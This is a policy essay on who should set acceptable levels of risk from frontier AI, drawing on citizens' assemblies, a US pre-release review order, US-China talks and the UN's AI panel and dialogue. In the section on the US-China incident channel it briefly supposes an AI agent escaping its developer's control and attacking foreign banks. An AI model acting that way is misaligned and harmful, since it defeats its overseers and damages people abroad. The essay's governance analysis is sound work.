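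Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, who were part of a team of 30 researchers that observed the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, describe it in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (2022). The organisers generated 300,000 phone numbers, reached 11,400 people and picked 190 candidates to fill quotas, aiming for an assembly of 150. They did not ask about climate views when choosing, and the members were more concerned about the environment than the French public. Each member was paid €84 a day. The convention cost €6.7 million in total, or about €45,000 per member.

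The members met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. Between sessions, technical advisers assessed their ideas and lawyers rewrote them in legal language, because Macron had asked for proposals that were ready to become law. The advisers and organisers had a lot of influence, but Giraudet and colleagues found that members kept their freedom of choice, for example by taking the carbon tax off the agenda.

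In June 2020 the members approved 149 proposals, nearly all by large majorities. The only one they rejected would have cut the working week from 35 to 28 hours. They voted with little technical information. The advisers had rated each group of measures only on a scale from low to high impact, and members saw the ratings just days before the vote. Nobody had fully worked out whether the proposals together would reach the 40% target.

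### How many proposals did France adopt?

A week later Macron rejected three of the proposals: a new preamble to the constitution, a 4% tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit. He accepted the other 146. The government carried out some through decrees and the budget, and put others into a climate bill, which parliament passed in July 2021.

Many citizens felt that Macron had broken his promise to pass on the proposals unfiltered, according to Natura Sciences, a French environmental news site. The German broadcaster DW reported that the climate bill contained fewer than half of the proposals. *An Analysis of the Climate Bill*, an article by Foulon and Delage for the consultancy Carbone 4, found that the bill included only 18 as the members had written them. Four years later, Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) found in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*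 that the convention had fared better than most people had assumed.

| Count | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DW | The climate bill before parliament debated it | Fewer than half of the proposals included |
| Foulon and Delage | The climate bill as of 4 May 2021 | 18 adopted as written, 105 in part, 26 left out |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | Longer-term effect on policy | 20% implemented, 51% implemented in modified form |

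The counts differ partly because they cover different dates and documents, but mainly because people disagree about when a weakened proposal counts as adopted. Members wanted a carbon score on all products and services by 2024, but the bill postponed a compulsory label until the results of trials were known. In *Tableau du Groupe d'appui*, an assessment for the convention's own support group, Martin and Geoffron (2021) classed this proposal as implemented. Foulon and Delage listed it among those that the bill had not adopted as written.

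The bill greatly weakened some proposals. Members wanted to end domestic flights wherever the train took less than four hours, but the bill set the limit at two and a half hours. They also wanted to ban advertising for the most polluting products, but the bill banned it only for fossil fuels. Martin and Geoffron described the advertising proposal as "very partially" implemented, because energy companies rarely advertise the fuels themselves and the ban left out the most polluting cars.

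In other cases the government did something different on the same subject. Members had asked for help for plastics factories, including ten-year research loans, to encourage compostable packaging. The government instead pointed to €80 million to help local councils deal with biodegradable waste. *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, by the French climate campaign network Réseau Action Climat, lists the members' proposal among 12 measures that the government counted as wholly or partly implemented but had left out of its 2021 budget bill.

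All these counts also give every proposal equal weight, so a rule about free samples in shops counts as much as compulsory home insulation. Emissions are a better measure. The government's study estimated that the measures in its bill would achieve between half and two-thirds of the 40% target, and France's High Council on Climate later suggested that the figure was lower.

The members met again in February 2021 and gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of the 96 valid votes were zeros, apparently a protest, but the average would have been only about 4.2 without them. The same members gave 7.6 out of 10 for how far citizens' assemblies can improve democracy.

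The convention had some influence. Averchenkova and colleagues found that several of its recommendations had not been part of the political debate before, so the government probably would not have adopted them at that time on its own. They also found that the government responded better to detailed recommendations and preferred incentives to regulation. Their study appeared through a network devoted to climate assemblies, which may have made them more generous, but the finding about regulation is not favourable to the convention.

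France may have done better than most countries. CAST's *Using citizens’ assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British research centre, concludes that national climate assemblies appear to have had limited influence so far, perhaps because governments struggle to fit the recommendations into their usual policymaking. Giraudet and colleagues cite Ireland as the main exception. Three referendums followed its assemblies, and voters agreed with the assembly in two. The French members voted against holding a referendum on most of their measures, so they never had that kind of public backing to press the government with.

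### Forty Swiss residents on AI

In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss federal university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI with the University of Geneva. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 completed a survey and 177 (about 1 in 40) volunteered for the assembly. The organisers drew 40 members, who met for four days over two weekends.

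The members chose five issues themselves:

- how far the state should be involved in AI
- access to AI, education and healthy use
- support for workers whose jobs change or disappear
- ways to tell human work from AI output
- responsible practices, including data protection and the fight against cybercrime

Their 20 proposals included a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. They summed up their view of the risks as "AI, good servant, bad master", writing that AI may be developing too fast for politics to keep up and asking for limits on the decisions AI systems can make by themselves.

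None of the proposals set a limit on catastrophic risk or dealt with the release of frontier models, although 63% of those surveyed in the region were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. An assembly is unlikely to produce a risk tolerance unless it is asked for one, and the organisers had asked the members for their priorities on AI in general, with only four days to cover topics from copyright to unemployment.

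The choice of host also matters. An EPFL professor gave the opening talk, and the members later recommended lasting funding for AI research, naming EPFL among their examples. They also viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the start. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they did not feel pushed. Still, an assembly on how much danger AI developers should be allowed to create would be more convincing if its host did no AI research.

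A British event in spring 2026 was shorter and less like a jury. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities and the wider public met for a day. They discussed skills, computing infrastructure and health data, and recommended that the UK set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society. A permanent body could return to the same question as models improve.

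### What opinion polls miss

Polls are much cheaper than assemblies, and they find widespread concern in several countries. The Quinnipiac poll found that 73% of Americans were worried and the Swiss survey found 63%, but the questions differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. In Britain, a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, cited by the University of Edinburgh, found that 60% of adults did not feel they had a meaningful say in government decisions about AI.

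These answers show that people are worried, but not what they would give up to reduce the worry. In the Swiss survey, 63% agreed that AI makes life simpler and more practical, and 69% called it a serious threat to privacy and data security, so at least 32% must have agreed with both statements. The survey had no question about how much convenience they would trade for more privacy. When asked who should be mainly responsible for governing AI, 27% said they did not know, the second most common answer. Many of them might form an opinion after a weekend of hearing evidence.

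Polls have the advantage of larger samples. If half the population holds a view, a random sample of 40 people could easily show support anywhere between 35% and 65%. With 734 people, the range is about 46% to 54%, although a low response rate can bias a sample of any size. An assembly could therefore work out a risk tolerance in detail, and a poll could then check whether people who had read a summary of the assembly's reasons found that tolerance acceptable.

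### Values in advance, technical judgements later

The case for using citizens' assemblies in AI governance depends on giving them questions of values and leaving technical and urgent questions to experts and officials. Engineers have no special authority on how much risk a society should bear, or for what benefits. Whether a particular model can help someone make a pathogen is a technical question, and the answer may depend on test results that are too dangerous to show to an assembly of 150 people. An assembly would also be too slow if a model had just been stolen and officials needed an answer within hours.

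The French experience supports this division. Members could judge which burdens were fair on people with low incomes, something the government had badly misjudged with its carbon tax. They had much more trouble estimating the combined effect of their proposals.

The two kinds of question overlap. To set a limit, members need some idea of how experts estimate such risks and how wrong the estimates might be. Experts also make a value judgement when they decide how cautious an estimate should be. So members would need technical advice on the limit and would need to tell the experts how to handle uncertainty.

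An assembly also could not meet before each release, because releases of frontier models can be weeks apart. The French convention took 261 days from its first session to its final vote, and it was planned to take four months even before strikes and the pandemic disrupted it. An assembly could instead set a risk tolerance in advance, which a regulator would apply to each model.

Suppose the members decide that all frontier models together may create at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that kills at least a million people. If five developers each release four models a year, and each release adds a separate risk, the regulator could allow each release a risk of 1 in 200,000. The members would have to make clear that their limit covers all releases combined, because if every developer applied 1 in 10,000 to each of its own releases, the total risk could reach 1 in 500 a year.

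The members should also decide what happens when estimates disagree. If testers put the risk from a new model somewhere between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 20,000, it may pass only on the lower estimate. Blocking release in such cases would protect non-users, but could also let one pessimistic tester delay useful models. The assembly could meet again each year to review how the regulator had handled these cases.

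A numerical limit is a detailed recommendation, which the French government tended to act on, but it is also regulation, which that government tended to avoid. Giraudet and colleagues want governments to commit beforehand to a procedure for responding to an assembly's proposals. For AI, a law could state before the assembly first meets who must apply the limit and what they must publish if they exceed it.

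A national assembly would include non-users, because selection by lot does not depend on having an account with any company. In the Swiss survey, 13% of people had used no AI tool in the past year. The assembly would leave out people abroad and people not yet born, although some members could speak for future people, as participants do in Future Design. In a worldwide assembly of 150 chosen in proportion to population, about six members would be American.

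### Landemore's plan for a global consultation

In August 2026 Landemore, one of the researchers who observed the French convention, proposed a way to consult the whole world. She would prefer in-person meetings in as many countries as possible, followed by a global assembly. Because there may not be time for that, she suggests starting with something faster and replacing it in stages.

In the first stage, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would combine the answers into a draft constitution for AI and show where regions disagree. In the second stage, people would discuss and correct the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. The third stage would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally with referendums, and a final global assembly that could approve,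 change or replace the earlier drafts.

Landemore acknowledges that the chatbot users in the first stage may not represent humanity, which would weaken the draft's legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of starting again. This reply is more reassuring for a draft that only states principles than for a decision about catastrophic risk, because people who die as a result of a bad limit cannot benefit from a later correction.

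According to Landemore, ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users and Gemini has more than 900 million. Even if nobody used more than one of them, the three would reach about 2.9 billion people, and more than 5 billion would have no part in the first draft.

The models may also distort what people tell them. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person surveyed, and some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any of the societies. Outsiders would find it hard to check how a model turned millions of answers into one text. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of their disagreements, but she accepts that a few companies would still control all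 the models. Her main remedy is to let human deliberation replace the first draft as soon as possible.

The final constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce and which governments violate daily, but which campaigners have used for decades to pressure them. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on AI chips. A developer could still ignore the text until some government made it law. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the global assembly, partly so that the process does not end up belonging to the technology companies that started it.

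## The United Nations, other countries and future generations

Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the world's citizens, but its members are governments, and few of them have jurisdiction over a frontier developer. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, institutions in China produced 35, and those everywhere else produced 13. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. The other 191 UN members mostly have to rely on those two governments or on the companies.

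### Early access for the US government

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the US government see some models before release. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The director bases this decision on classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities. A developer can then give the government up to 30 days with the model before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order rules out any mandatory licence.

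The threshold concerns cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone start an epidemic but had only mediocre hacking ability would not be covered. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) add in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order does not mention testing and gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models. A separate government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with five American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear whether its evaluations will connect to the new arrangement.

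The arrangement has also been less voluntary than the order suggests. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. The legal publication Lawfare (2026) describes the result as a "de facto" licensing system.

### What other countries get from it

People abroad can benefit indirectly. If American officials learn that a model can break into widely used hospital software, and the software's makers fix the flaw, patients in Kenya are safer too. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate such fixes.

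But the order gives foreign governments no access of their own. The European Commission had to negotiate with Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model launched in April, and confirmed a deal the day before Trump signed the order, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The EU's large market and its own AI law probably helped, but most countries have neither.

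They can't easily check the American work either, because the benchmark is classified and confidentiality rules protect what developers share. In November, The Information (2026) reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

American testers may also overlook dangers that are obvious elsewhere. The UN panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. For example, it says safeguards designed for other countries may not fit scams in East Africa that use local languages and mobile money. A tester in Nairobi is more likely than one at the NSA to check whether a model will help with such a scam.

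Dependence on American decisions creates a second problem, because a government that can stop a dangerous release can also cut off other countries' hospitals and businesses. Tanner and colleagues report that after the US government held back Anthropic's models, many countries in a US-led technology partnership wanted reassurance that they would keep their access.

### The American and Chinese talks

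After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported that month. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that none of the written statements included this point.

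The incident channel could protect people in other countries. If an AI agent escaped its Chinese developer's control and began attacking foreign banks, a quick warning to Washington might help contain it. But a third country whose banks were attacked would depend on one of the two governments to pass the warning on. The talks do not appear to have produced any limit on the risk a developer may impose, at home or abroad.

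### How the UN chose 40 scientists

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies that include the countries missing from these arrangements. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments and others discuss it.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set the rules for choosing the panel. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them for their expertise, with attention to geography and gender, and the Assembly appointed them to three-year terms. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and all had to disclose conflicts of interest.

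| UN regional group | Members of the panel |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including North America and Australia) | 15 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 |
| Africa | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 |

The panel is far more balanced than the industry, though the Western group has about 12% of the world's people and more than a third of the seats. The panel's members come from 37 countries, so 156 UN member states have no national on it. Members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from any government. A computer scientist from Burkina Faso can therefore tell colleagues how a failure would affect the country, but has no mandate to speak for its people.

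The founding resolution passed by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States insisted on a vote on the appointments. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, cast by the United States and Paraguay. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian member had close links to Russian state institutions, including a large bank.

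### What the panel may publish, and what it found

The panel may publish one report a year, plus shorter briefs on subjects it chooses. These must be relevant to policy but must not recommend any. The UN does not review or approve the findings, and the panel cannot make rules. It must also exclude military matters, so it can consider a terrorist group's use of AI to make a pathogen but not a state weapons programme, even though the people infected would be in the same position.

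The panel's members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. They found that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. This leaves governments with what the panel calls an evidence dilemma, because if they wait for clear proof of a danger, it may be too late to act. The panel said it could not yet draw confident conclusions in some areas, including the risk of non-state groups making biological weapons. Yoshua Bengio, one of its two chairs, said that science currently cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations (2026)).

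The report also describes a diffuse harm that testing in English would not detect. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", and the patient who receives that message may never have chosen to use AI.

A fuller report is due in 2027. An annual report will come too late to warn about most individual models, though the panel could publish a brief sooner.

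### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries. At five minutes per delegation, speeches would have taken over 13 hours.

The dialogue cannot regulate anyone. Its main product is a summary by its two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an abstract of the first summary, lists four areas of emerging agreement: that AI has great promise as well as risks, that countries need the capacity to develop and govern it, that human rights and children need protection, and that nobody can govern AI alone. A developer could accept all four points without changing its plans for releasing a model.

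Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, nevertheless see the meeting as a rare opportunity as other kinds of international cooperation shrink. Tanner and colleagues describe a July discussion in which experts disagreed about the meeting. Several thought Geneva had given governments in the global South their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found the talks there too abstract.

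The next dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly more definite task. Its chairs must consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for AI governance. These will contribute to a wider UN review of digital cooperation, at which the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel and the dialogue.

### Access to unpublished evidence

Neither the panel nor the dialogue has a right to see developers' unpublished evidence about risk, and neither has the power to demand documents or test a model. The Assembly asked the panel to analyse "existing research". The panel reports that even governments' experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

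A developer could volunteer more, since the panel may consult outside experts informally. But the panel's account of how it wrote its first report describes only meetings among its members. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, whereas much of the evidence about a frontier model exists only inside the company that built it.

### The envoy for future generations

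In September 2024, UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* reports that the declaration formally recognised the need to consider future generations in decisions. Governments had argued over every sentence for months, according to the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024).

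The declaration also mentions a Special Envoy for Future Generations, but governments agreed only to "take note" of the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint one. In UN documents, that phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The UN page *Paragraph 32(a)*, which tracks progress on the proposal, describes an envoy who would help governments carry out the declaration and argue for policies that extend beyond short-term cycles. Unlike Welsh public bodies, which must respond to their commissioner's advice, governments would not have to respond to the envoy's.

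The UN announced in October 2024 that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, would make the appointment. Officials then drafted terms of reference and a budget, but the UN put the appointment "temporarily on hold" because of its finances and a wider reform programme. What happens next depends on further decisions by member states. In SOIF's *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, campaigners urged governments to support an appointment.

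Nobody appeared to hold the envoy post in early December 2026. United Nations University's podcast *Episode 16*, published on 1 December, was still discussing how to promote creating such envoys. Guterres leaves office at the end of the month, so his successor would have to take up the proposal. Nobody has used the office to speak about AI, and the UN's description of the job doesn't single AI out.

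An envoy could help on AI without new powers by persuading some UN members to ask the panel for a brief on harms that later generations could not reverse. The panel has said it is ready to take on tasks set by members. The brief would add a new subject to those the panel has announced, which include the environment and child safety.

### Whom governments speak for

A government has a better claim to represent its living citizens than a company's trustees do, at least if those citizens can vote it out. But many governments do not face free elections, and even elected ones want things from the countries that host the developers.

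The consultations before the Geneva meeting, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, suggest that this affects their priorities. Governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Ministers may accept some danger in return for growth, and they may also see lack of access as a danger in itself. The UN panel reports that AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, saving thousands from blindness where follow-up care was available. Capacity also includes the ability to test models. The other groups chose to take part, so their ranking isn't a measure of public opinion either.

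Competition between countries creates a larger problem. In the earlier example of a release with a million expected deaths worldwide, about 40,000 of the victims would be American and 170,000 Chinese. Suppose preventing the risk would cost the United States $1 trillion, and value each life at $10 million, as Jones does:

| Whose deaths count | Expected deaths | Value of preventing them |
|---|---|---|
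| Americans | 40,000 | $0.4 trillion |
| Americans and Chinese | 210,000 | $2.1 trillion |
| Everyone alive | 1 million | $10 trillion |

A US government that counted only the benefits to Americans would refuse to pay for prevention. A deal with China could leave both countries better off, for example if China offered matching safeguards in return. But if prevention cost $3 trillion, the two governments together would still refuse, even though the world would gain far more than that.

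Governments sometimes give foreigners more consideration than this. But the first Trump administration ignored them completely in its estimates of the social cost of carbon, and the current administration described advanced technology to the General Assembly as a matter of "economic and strategic competition".

Involving more governments means that more living people are represented, but future people still aren't. All 193 UN member states could agree to leave a danger to their successors, and people born in 2090 couldn't vote those governments out. The declaration doesn't change this, because the governments that adopted it would have to enforce it themselves.

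### A universal forum or a small group with access

The best argument for a small group is that its members can examine the model. A government with access before release can find a flaw and press the developer to fix it. It can also keep dangerous test results secret, which 193 delegations could not do. The group would need very few governments, since the United States and China have 90% of the computing power in the largest clusters.

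The members of such a group might also agree on whatever suits them. Both governments want powerful AI for their own economies and armed forces, and people elsewhere could not tell whether those governments had accepted a risk for good reasons. The UN panel cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in major discussions of AI governance. It also considers the global South especially vulnerable to misuse of AI, because countries there have fewer resources to limit the damage. A universal forum gives those countries a place to object and sometimes lets them do more, as when Vanuatu used the General Assembly to obtain the world court's opinion on climate change.

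A smaller membership does not guarantee access. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries). It too is a review of current scientific evidence, not an inspection of unreleased models. The United States and China are building rival groupings for other purposes. The American one is about supply chains for chips and minerals. Twenty-nine countries have joined the Chinese one, but experts at the July discussion saw few clear commitments in it.

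For a particular release, a few governments with access probably protect non-users better than a universal forum without it, because they might stop a dangerous model in time. But those governments have a much weaker claim to decide how much danger everyone else should accept. The universal forum should decide that, and it could also check how the smaller group uses its access.

The wider forum would need information to do this. A government that had examined a model could send the UN panel a short statement of which dangers it tested for, which languages it tested in, and whether the model was released. The statement could leave out anything that might help an attacker. The United States may refuse. The Inquirer reports that its delegate said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies." But sending the panel this information would not give it any authority over a release.

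Developers could also act without waiting for a government. Anthropic already provides for outside reviewers to read its risk reports almost unredacted. It could offer the same version to a few panel members who agreed to keep the dangerous details secret, and they could then say publicly whether the published version was a fair summary, perhaps in time for the New York meeting in May 2027.
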